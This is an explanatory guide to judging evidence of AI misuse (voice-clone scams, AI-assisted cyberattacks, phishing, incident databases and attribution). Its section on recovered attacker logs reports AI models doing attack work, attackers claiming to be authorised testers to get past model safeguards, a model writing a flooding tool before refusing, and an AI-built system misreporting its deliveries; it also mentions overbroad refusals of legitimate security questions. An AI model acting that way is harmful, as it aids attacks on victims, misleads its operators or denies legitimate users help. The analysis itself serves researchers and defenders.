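# How to tell plausible AI misuse threats from ones that have been observed

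## What is the difference between a possible, an observed and a common threat?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Most discussion of it concerns four fields: cyberattacks; scams that use synthetic voices or deepfakes (faked images, sound or video of real people); influence operations, in which a state or group covertly tries to move public opinion; and the making of biological weapons. The evidence varies widely between these fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that AI-assisted fraud was well documented but that there was little systematic data on how often it happens. For biological weapons, the evidence included test results. Several AI companies had also added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make such weapons.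 How far the models raise the actual risk remained uncertain.

Public warnings often don't distinguish between possible, observed and common threats. Readers can't tell from "Criminals can clone your grandson's voice" whether the warning is based on a laboratory test, one police file or a study of thousands of calls.

### Five levels of evidence

Evidence about an attack can reach five levels:

1. Conjecture: someone has argued that the attack could work.
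2. Demonstration: researchers have made it work under stated conditions. Such a test is a feasibility demonstration.
3. Attempt: a real attacker has tried it, and there is evidence that the attacker used AI. Observed use begins here.
4. Harm: a real attempt has cost somebody money, data, health or something else of value, and investigators have confirmed both the loss and the use of AI.
5. Prevalence: someone has measured how common the attack is in a defined population over a defined period.

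A threat is possible if someone has conjectured or demonstrated it, and observed if someone has attempted it at least once. Measuring a threat's prevalence can show that it is common or rare, so an attack whose prevalence researchers have measured may be less worrying than one they have only demonstrated.

Showing that a threat is possible, observed or common takes a different kind of evidence in each case. A laboratory that raises a method's success rate from 60 to 95 per cent has a better demonstration, but it has not learned whether criminals use the method. Their use of it depends on whether they have heard of it, whether it pays better than what they already do, and whether they can reach victims with it. Influence operations show how much experimental results can differ from what happens in practice. In the experiments that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, AI-written material changed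 people's opinions at least as well as material by non-expert humans. Yet when AI companies investigated real influence operations that had used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the content widely. One likely reason is that the experiments supplied readers, while real operations have to reach them, which often costs more than writing the message.

The levels rank threats by the strength of the evidence for them, and they don't describe stages that every attack goes through. Criminals may use a method before any researcher has tested it, in which case the first good evidence of the threat is an actual theft.

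### One phone call, five levels

An elderly woman answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson. He says that he has had an accident, that he needs money within the hour, and that she must not tell his parents. She is hearing a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person.

Showing that scammers could clone a relative's voice for a phone call takes only true premises and a sensible argument. Impostors posed as relatives long before there was software to help them, and many people have put recordings of their voices online. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) write in *Robocalls* that speech synthesis and translation tools let callers produce speech in languages they do not understand. These facts make the scam plausible, but none of them describes an actual call made with a cloned voice.

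For a demonstration, researchers have to show that the cloned voice deceives people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. That is strong evidence that the voice can deceive, but the caller also needs a sample of the grandson's voice, the grandmother's number, quick answers to her questions and a way to collect the money. Other researchers have tested the conversation. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, ViKing, which connected a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line and got sensitive information from participants in controlled experiments. A full demonstration of the grandson call would combine a cloned voice with a conversation like ViKing's.

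Showing that an attempt happened requires evidence about a particular call. Useful evidence includes a recording, files on a suspect's computer, and account records from the company whose software made the voice (a form of provider telemetry). The grandmother's impression is much weaker evidence than it seems. Bhatti and colleagues played 22 people 16 short openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by commercial AI voices. On average, listeners classified 37.5 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most mistook six of the eight AI clips for human, and most mistook five of the eight human clips for AI. The experiment was small and used generic voices, so it doesn't show how well a grandmother would judge a copy of a voice she has known for twenty years. Still, a human impostor sobbing down a bad line can also sound exactly like her grandson, so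 "it sounded exactly like him" is as poor a reason as "it sounded robotic" for deciding whether a caller used AI.

Showing harm also requires a bank record, and the loss must come from the same call that used the cloned voice. Bengio and colleagues report documented cases in which ordinary people sent money to impostors posing as a loved one. If the grandmother hangs up and calls her grandson, the case is still only an attempt, however good the clone was.

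Prevalence is the hardest to establish, because it requires information about calls in which nothing of interest happened. Measuring it means defining a population (all scam calls to private numbers in one country in one year, say), drawing a fair sample and establishing whether the voice in each call was synthetic. Altwlkany and colleagues, at the communications company Infobip, show how such a measurement could begin. Between June 2025 and February 2026, they ran a honeypot of more than 100,000 phone numbers, kept only to see who would call them, and analysed records of 8.7 million calls. They knew how many numbers they were monitoring, a total that a collection of victims' stories can't provide.

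Even so, a honeypot is poorly suited to studying this scam, because its numbers belong to nobody and a caller who picks victims by their families will not choose them. The honeypot also affected the calls it received. When it answered and played a warning about recording, call volume fell, at times to a tenth of its previous level. The word "spoofing" can also mislead, because counts of spoofed calls usually measure false numbers rather than imitated voices. Altwlkany and colleagues distinguish caller-ID spoofing, which puts a false number on the victim's screen, from voice spoofing, which imitates a person.

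### Use, uplift and frequency

News reports of an "AI-powered" attack tend to merge three questions: whether the attacker used AI, whether AI made a difference, and how often such attacks happen. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the other two.

Uplift is the difference AI makes compared with what the attacker would have done without it. Researchers measure it by giving people the same task with and without an AI system and comparing the results. The comparison group needs a realistic alternative, such as ordinary internet access, or the measured uplift will include help that a search engine would have given. In biology, the law and the danger of publishing the results restrict such studies, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

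Suppose a gang making the grandson call gets paid on two calls in every hundred with human actors, and on three with voice clones. The uplift is one successful call per hundred. A newspaper that counted all three as losses caused by AI would overstate the effect threefold. AI can also provide uplift that the success rate doesn't measure, for example by letting a gang place more calls in a day, or by enabling people to run the scam who otherwise couldn't.

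Bengio and colleagues treat these questions separately in their review of cyberattacks, which covers evidence published before December 2025. For each type of attack, they list the trend, the confirmed uses of AI, and their judgement of how much AI contributed. Theft of data and passwords was rising, and there were signs that AI helped some attackers, but they judged that AI's contribution to the rise was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They added that some of the attackers would probably not have acted without AI, so uplift can be large for a few people but small overall. For phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), they thought it very likely that AI had contributed, because it is clearly capable of the work and several sources report attackers using it. This evidence establishes demonstration and attempt, and it makes a contribution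 to the trend likely, but it does not measure the size of that contribution.

Knowledge of how attackers use AI in cyber operations comes mainly from incident reports and from threat intelligence, the findings that AI companies and security firms publish about attackers they have detected. According to Bengio and colleagues, these sources "rarely allow for confident attribution" of a trend to AI. A rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, from unrelated changes in crime, or from better detection, which raises the count even if the number of attacks stays the same. Records that cover only attacks in which someone found AI also include no similar attacks without it, so they cannot show what would have happened without AI. More such records since 2025 have strengthened the evidence that attackers use AI, but they lack the same comparison.

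### Exposure and base rates

How common a threat is depends on both the number of incidents and the exposure, which is the number of people, systems or occasions on which the harm could have occurred. A poor choice of exposure can change the answer completely. In the telephone honeypot data that Altwlkany and colleagues analysed, numbers outside the United States received 432,538 calls. That is 44.8 calls for each foreign number that received any, but 4.25 for each foreign number the researchers held. American numbers received 34.6 calls per number reached, so foreign numbers look harder hit by the first measure, but they were hit far less than American ones by the second. The researchers prefer the second measure for judging how heavily callers target a region, because the first leaves out numbers that received no calls. Statistics drawn only from victims similarly leave out everyone who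 was exposed but not harmed.

A base rate is how common something is before one considers the details of a particular case. If a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of cloned voices and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human ones, the share of its alarms that are right depends on how many calls use clones. If one scam call in a hundred does, then among 1,000 scam calls the detector will flag 9 of the 10 clones and 99 of the 990 human voices. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, about 8 per cent, are right. If half of all scam calls used clones, 90 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Anyone interpreting an alarm therefore relies on an estimate of prevalence, even if it is only a guess. The listeners in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues could barely tell cloned voices from human ones, so one listener's verdict should hardly move the estimate from the base rate.

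### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Misuse counts as use, and financial loss counts as harm to property, so a scam call that uses AI to impersonate someone's grandson is an incident if the victim loses money. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

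The OECD's public monitor sorts news reports by these definitions, and two of its entries illustrate the difference. *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* is labelled an "incident". It describes a case reported in November 2025, in which hackers used an AI model against about 30 organisations and stole data from several. *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Outpace Traditional Defenses, Escalating Global Security Risks*, based on news from the following month, is labelled a "hazard". It covers expert warnings and a Stanford test of a hacking system, although its title suggests actual attacks.

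Perset and Aranda include both risks and near misses under "hazard", so the term covers a conjecture, a laboratory test and a real scam call that failed. "Incident" is narrower, but calling an event an incident does not establish that AI provided uplift, since harm to which AI led "indirectly" might have happened anyway. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, so a cloned-voice call that a grandmother saw through would be an incident under its definition but a hazard under Perset and Aranda's. The paper also notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

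Security specialists have scales closer to the five levels. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" grade for the evidence behind each technique. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users rank emerging and mature threats by this grade. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* explains a similar grade in CVSS, a standard for scoring software flaws.

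| Level | MITRE ATLAS | CVSS 4.0 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | no grade | Unreported | hazard, if plausible |
| Demonstration | Feasible (research setting) or Demonstrated (realistic system) | Proof of Concept | hazard |
| Attempt | Realized | Attacked | hazard, if no harm followed |
| Harm | Realized | Attacked | incident |
| Prevalence | no grade | no grade | no term |

None of them has a grade for prevalence, so a technique that one gang used once and one that thousands use daily are both labelled "Realized".

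### Two errors

It is a mistake to treat a possible threat as common, or to assume that misuse isn't happening because nobody has reported it. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

The two mistakes harm different people. When officials or companies mistake a demonstration for a wave of attacks, the people who live with their response are harmed. Bank customers pay for voice detectors while most of the fraud may be arriving by other routes. Security staff find that an AI model refuses legitimate questions about malicious code, a side effect of overly broad safeguards that Bengio and colleagues warn about. When officials assume that a lack of reports means a lack of attacks, the attackers' next victims get no warning.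 Reports can stay scarce because people and institutions that have lost money to AI-enabled fraud are often too embarrassed to come forward.

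## How do investigators establish that an attacker used AI?

Evidence that an attacker used AI ranges from a company's server records to a frightened person's memory of a phone call. Its strength depends on what it proves, how it can mislead, and whether others can check it independently.

### Provider telemetry

The company that runs an AI model can see what a customer typed, when, from which account, and what the model did next. This is the most direct evidence tying an attacker to AI. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, could tell that the model was carrying out the attacks rather than just advising the attackers, because the work passed through the company's systems.

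An AI provider's telemetry is weaker evidence of what happened outside its own systems. In May 2026 someone flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with malicious uploads. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages, and researchers linked the campaign to OpenAI's agents. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, OpenAI confirmed that the campaign had used its platform but had not verified the claims about the uploads. RubyGems, which had the uploads, could not confirm that AI had written them.

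When an attacker uses a stolen account, the provider's records identify the account's owner instead of the attacker. If an attacker runs a model on his own computer, no provider has any records of it.

Hardly anyone outside the company can check its telemetry. The AI Incident Database lists many news stories about the Claude campaign, including some from the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, but they all trace back to Anthropic's announcement, so their number doesn't strengthen the evidence. Independent confirmation would come from a victim or a government finding traces of the same intrusion on its own machines.

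### Prompts recovered from attackers' machines

AI coding assistants leave logs on the computers where they run. If an attacker exposes such a computer to the internet by mistake, investigators can read the attacker's instructions and see which tools the model used. Investigators can often learn the attacker's goal from these instructions, which may not be clear from the malware alone.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of hackers' AI chat logs in August 2026. One of its researchers explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the team gathered files hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Talos describes the collection as a "significant corpus" but gives no total, so readers can't work out how common any behaviour in it was. It does give session counts for some cases: 5 with the operator of a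 bulk-mail system, 64 with a Portuguese-speaking security tester, and 2 very long ones in which an assistant took more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking user.

Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what he could do with AI. Novices could get a model to build working tools but struggled to repair or improve them. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic but showed little understanding of how it worked. The model began to refuse once his purpose became clear, but it had already written the basic tool. After that, he had to argue with it over each repair.

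Skilled attackers built far more. The operators of one toolkit, Hephaestus, divided the work of an intrusion among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, which could complete it from start to finish unattended. Talos found that the operators had compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. A French speaker with modest programming skills but some experience of running intrusions fell between these extremes. He used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. He listed 9,180 machines as targets and collected files from 54 of them.

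A case from June 2026 fits Talos's conclusion less well. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the research firm OALABS obtained more than 1,000 AI sessions from one attacker. He had copied his AI agents onto someone else's server, and the owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to the researchers. The attacker typed vague requests, let Claude work out the rest, and breached at least 14 companies. He seems to have achieved more than Talos's novices, although nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

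The OALABS case also shows why recovered logs can be better than telemetry. The attacker's copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, so account records might have led investigators to the developer. The logs contained a CV with the attacker's full name on it, which he had asked Claude to edit.

Neither collection measures uplift, because nobody knows what these people would have done without AI. Logs can mislead in other ways too:

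- AI on an attacker's machine may have had no part in the attack. Talos studied a man who secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once. He used AI throughout his servers, but the recovered conversations don't connect it to the mining tools.
- A plan in a log may have gone no further. A model drafted a series of politically charged emails for the bulk-mail operator, and Talos could not confirm that he sent any of them.
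- The model's account of its own work may be wrong. The same operator's AI-built system reported that it had delivered 2,050 of 2,050 messages, a figure he himself found suspicious.
- The user may have had permission. Attackers often claim to be authorised security testers in order to get past a model's safeguards, but real testers write the same thing. Talos could not always tell them apart, and judged at least one to be a legitimate researcher.

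Even when investigators prove that an operation used AI and caused harm, the AI may not have caused the harm. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who set the Chinese model DeepSeek to attack targets by itself. Login barriers stopped those attacks, but the hacker also attacked manually with conventional methods and took data that way.

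Other investigators can check recovered logs if whoever holds the files shares them. Text files are easy to alter, so logs are stronger evidence when they are found with other traces of the crime. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes such a find by the security firm SOCRadar. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and affiliates are partners who carry out attacks with a ransomware group's software. On seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two groups, SOCRadar found AI chats together with stolen passwords and 46 versions of the file-locking program. Such finds aren't a fair sample of attackers, since careful ones seldom leave their servers open.

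### Malware that calls a language model

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) names two families that Google reported, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which get commands and code from a model. Analysts can search the malware file for the prompts and for an API key, which identifies a customer to the model's provider. Any laboratory with a copy of the malware can repeat the analysis, so this is the easiest kind of evidence to check.

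Finding a key for an AI service in a file is weak evidence that an attacker used AI. In SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, researchers searched a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and found more than 7,000 that contained AI keys. Most were harmless programs whose keys had leaked, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. To find real malware, the researchers also had to search for prompts and judge whether their purpose was malicious.

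Network traffic can also mislead investigators. Analysts at the internet company Akamai examined a malicious file that contacted a web address in the format that AI services use. They expected to find a model writing code for the malware, but the requests lacked the headers those services require. The address was actually a channel for the attacker to control the malware.

Even malware that calls a model may never have been used in an attack. The security firm ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware after finding samples on VirusTotal. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, as NYU Tandon explained in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET's technical analysis still held, but the firm added a note that the malware was a proof of concept rather than something criminals had deployed.

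### Recordings

A recording of a suspicious call lets several experts independently examine the voice or face. But few people record their calls, and a phone line removes some of the detail that might distinguish a synthetic voice from a real one. Software that flags cloned voices has the base-rate problem described earlier. If clones are rare, most of its alarms will be false.

Investigators can sometimes prove that the person who seems to be speaking on a recording was somewhere else at the time. That establishes impersonation but not AI use, because a human mimic could have made the call. Files from the caller's computer or records from a voice-cloning company would be much stronger evidence of AI use than the sound of the recording.

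### Code that looks machine-written

Investigators often have only what the attacker produced. In May 2026 Google disclosed that criminals had developed an attack on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) treats AI's role as "confirmed" by features of the code, such as tutorial-style comments and patterns typical of AI. These features support an inference, but they are weaker evidence than a record of a model writing the code. Their weight depends on how often human programmers write attack code with the same features.

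Signs of AI use in code are easy to lose. An attacker can delete the comments, and compiling the code usually removes them anyway. The signs can also appear when the attacker never used AI, because so much ordinary software now contains AI-written code that he may have copied some. Anyone with the code can look for these signs, but without a measured error rate, two analysts may reasonably disagree about what they mean.

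Figures for the share of malware written with AI help deserve particular suspicion. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) cites data from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that put the share at 2 per cent of detections in 2021 and 50 per cent in 2025, which would mean 110.6 million AI-assisted detections in 2025. The yearly percentages (2, 5, 15, 30 and 50) look more like a projection than a measurement, and the series starts before ChatGPT existed. Anyone making such a count would need to show how they recognised AI assistance and how often they were wrong.

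### Phishing text that looks machine-written

Researchers have measured detection more thoroughly for text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector labels as AI, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it labels as human.

Detectors have scored highly in published tests on AI-written phishing emails, but some of these results are weak evidence that a detector can tell AI writing from human writing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites one detector that identified AI-written phishing with a 98.96 per cent success rate. It also cites a system that scored 91 per cent on the F1 measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms, on 333 AI-written emails aimed at particular people. That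 system's task was to recognise phishing, whoever wrote it. Researchers at Teesside University reported 96 per cent accuracy from writing style, but their test used only 63 emails and one language model. One of their most useful clues was urgent wording, which is also common in phishing written by humans.

Results like these may not hold for emails from real criminals, who use models that the researchers didn't test. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) identified text from unknown models as a fundamental difficulty. The email security firm Sublime Security cites a mathematical result that even the best possible detector gets worse as AI text becomes more like human text. It adds that most AI-written email is harmless, so even a correct detection is poor evidence that a message is malicious.

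For the same reasons, any estimate of how much phishing AI writes depends on the detector. Suppose that a detector flags a share *s* of a batch of emails, with a false positive rate *f* and a false negative rate *m*. If the true AI-written share is *p*, the flagged emails consist of AI-written ones that the detector caught and human ones that it got wrong:

s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Rearranging gives the true share:

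p = (s − f) / (1 − m − f)

If a detector flags 40 per cent of a set of emails and misses 20 per cent of the AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written emails depends on how often it wrongly flags human-written ones. The true share is about 49 per cent if the detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of human-written emails, and about 38 per cent if it wrongly flags 15 per cent.

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught. They measured the false positive rate on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which were almost certainly written by humans. They also generated emails with various models to see how many the detectors would catch. With their most precise detector, they estimated that by April 2025 AI had written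 at least 51 per cent of the spam and 14 per cent of the business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier. All three detectors showed AI's share rising steadily.

This is much better evidence than a count of suspicious phrases, but it has limits. The false negative rate is uncertain because nobody knows which models the criminals used. The false positive rate may have changed since 2022 if people now write differently. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, and Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) notes that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The much-quoted "half" also refers to spam, which includes plenty of unwanted advertising, and it doesn't measure how much AI helped attackers. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing and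 had not changed their strategies.

Estimates from other companies may measure something different. Mimecast, another email security firm, looked for AI writing in email generally, including harmless messages, so its percentages could differ widely from those of Hao and colleagues even if both are correct. Mimecast also lists "I hope this message finds you well" as one of the signs of AI writing in malicious examples, but office workers used that phrase long before ChatGPT.

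### Boasts and impressions

An attacker who claims to use AI may be telling the truth, but may also want to frighten victims or attract customers. Criminals sell one another chatbots with names such as FraudGPT and DarkGPT. Zawya, citing earlier research by Talos, reports that many of these "AI tools" are themselves scams. An advertisement shows only that the seller expects AI to attract buyers. An investigator has to get a copy of the product to learn whether it works or contains any AI.

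A victim's impression that a caller's voice was AI-generated is the weakest evidence of AI use. The victim's account can establish that a call took place and what the caller asked for, but the listeners tested by Bhatti and colleagues did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. Without a recording, nobody can check the impression. The victim can often help more by providing the caller's number or the bank account that received the money, since either may lead investigators to the caller's equipment.

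### How one ledger grades the evidence

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public ledger of cyberattacks since 2023 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. Its creator, the security writer Daniel Miessler, drew the entries from published reports and gave each one of three grades:

- Confirmed: the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a model.
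- Strong: a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as machine-written code or comments.
- Suspected: AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from one secondary source or based on the attacker's own claim.

On 17 November 2026 the ledger held 289 reported attacks, with 146 graded "confirmed", 110 "strong" and 33 "suspected". The confirmed cases include the deepfake video call that defrauded the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong in 2024. The ransomware group FunkSec is graded "strong". A well-known fake-kidnapping call from 2023, in which Jennifer DeStefano heard what she took to be her daughter's voice, is graded only "suspected".

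An attack can be graded "confirmed" on one company's word. Of the 289 attacks, 201 have one independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Since only 57 attacks of any grade have a second independent publisher, at least 89 of the 146 confirmed attacks lack one. The grade also applies only to the use of AI, not to the harm, so a 2024 attempt to deceive the password company LastPass with a fake of its chief executive's voice has the same grade as the Arup fraud.

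The yearly totals rise steeply, as does the number of attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself, either alone or with partial human direction:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Together with the recovered logs, these figures leave little doubt that attackers now use AI for substantial work, but they don't establish how fast the practice is growing. Miessler warns on the site that the counts show "what got noticed and written up", which may differ from what happened. He built the ledger over a few weeks in late 2026 (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*), so he had to find the older cases in retrospect. The share of attacks in which AI did the work, 45 per cent in 2026, may also be too high for attacks in general, because people are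 more likely to write about a hack that AI ran by itself than one in which it only corrected spelling. One company's publishing decisions can noticeably change a year's total. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked hacking groups that OpenAI reported for using ChatGPT, all in February.

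## What can incident databases show?

An incident database gathers public reports of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. A single well-sourced entry can establish that a threat has occurred. Totals are much harder to interpret, although people often quote them as a measure of how fast AI misuse is growing. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026. The two probably draw on many of the same news stories, so differences in how they collect, admit and merge reports must account for much of the gap.

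### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some also set up keyword alerts or search actively.

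Human editors then decide what to admit. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five questions:

- Did a specific event happen, or a traceable series of events?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI?
- Did someone suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
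- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Asking what would have happened without AI is similar to asking about uplift, but editors have to answer from press reports, with no comparison group. According to the guide, editors also record public allegations of harm without ruling on whether each one is true.

Harm counts as "near" when something outside the AI system prevented it. For example, editors can include a case in which a bank employee stops a grandmother from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. They usually can't include cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed, so a model's refusal to help a scammer normally won't appear in the database.

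Editors add every later article about an event, including reports of lawsuits and official investigations, to its existing entry. They may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident and also give one of its attacks a separate entry if it is useful on its own. One entry can therefore represent a single phone call or an operation with thousands of targets. Studies that describe a pattern without identifiable cases go into a separate category called "issues".

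The OECD's monitor relies on software for most of this work, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the majority decides the event's label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

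Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them. The OECD's description gives two figures for how many new incidents and hazards this produces each day, about 10 and about 30. The OECD does not independently verify the news stories. It has used this method only since November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match, so differences between the periods before and after that date may partly result from the change of method.

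### Duplicates, composite stories and missing cases

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that the software is likely to mistake later articles for separate events. A fraud that makes the news in March, leads to an arrest in June and reaches court the following year could be counted as three incidents.

Duplicate and composite stories can inflate incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or composite stories, meaning articles that discuss a general pattern or combine many cases. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

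Composite stories distorted the AI Incident Database in a different way. It had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a language model's estimates of how many harmful conversations each entry represented added up to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of that total came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

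Companies' statistics can also enter a database as if they were events. In February 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reported an 89 per cent increase since 2024 in "the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". "AI-enabled" describes the attackers, so some of the attacks may not have involved AI. For example, a gang might carry out 100 attacks in one year and 189 in the next, and use AI once each year to translate an email. Attacks by this AI-enabled adversary would have risen by 89 per cent, even though the number of attacks that used AI had stayed the same.

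The headline of CrowdStrike's press release shortened the finding to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". The OECD monitor's entry for the same report is titled *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes*. Its machine-written summary also describes a surge, and the monitor labels the entry an "incident" on the grounds that the attacks caused theft and data breaches. Those harms may well be real, but the event behind the entry is the publication of a report, and it adds one to the count just as a theft from a named company would. Anyone using the monitor to check CrowdStrike's claim would therefore be relying partly on CrowdStrike's own report.

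The OECD lists another CrowdStrike report from 2026 as an incident, under the title *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors would normally file either of these aggregate reports as an issue.

Most cases never enter a database, though some stories enter several times. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case has to pass. In the grandson call, someone must notice the fraud, realise the caller used AI, make a record that survives and get it to somebody who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database.

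Cases that reach incident databases are disproportionately sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI, with an English-speaking victim who has the means to complain. A deepfake video call that costs a multinational company millions is much more likely to be recorded than a cloned-voice call that takes a month's income from a pensioner in a country with few reporters, even if thousands of others have had the same call. Governments may also keep terrorism-related cases secret, so a lack of public records of biological misuse is harder to interpret.

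### Why reports can rise while risk falls

Three quantities determine the number of reports:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being reported

An invented example shows how far the number of reports can depart from the risk:

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Harm per 1,000 exposures | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Cases of harm | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
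| Chance of being reported | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The risk per exposure has halved, although someone who saw only the reports would conclude that the danger had tripled. The number of cases has still risen by half, which matters more to a police force or a victims' charity than the risk per exposure.

The yearly total in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 incidents to 362, an increase of 55 per cent. If the chance of an incident being reported stayed the same, harm per exposure rose by 55 per cent if exposure was constant, but fell by about 22 per cent if exposure doubled. We can't tell from the total which is closer to the truth, and for a database that covers everything from chatbots to cars, it isn't clear what would count as one exposure. The yearly totals in the ledger of AI hacking incidents have the same problem.

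Better data on self-driving cars makes it possible to estimate a crash rate as well as count crashes. American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, and the industry publishes estimates of the miles its cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that annual mileage grew from about 57 million to about 187 million over the same period. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to about 5.4.

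Misuse is harder to study because attackers don't disclose how many attacks they attempt. Whether an attack is reported also depends on whether somebody notices it and recognises that it used AI. As voice clones improve, fewer victims may realise that they heard one, so fraud could rise while reports fall. Press interest can increase the number of reports, because after a famous case editors run stories that they would have ignored a year earlier.

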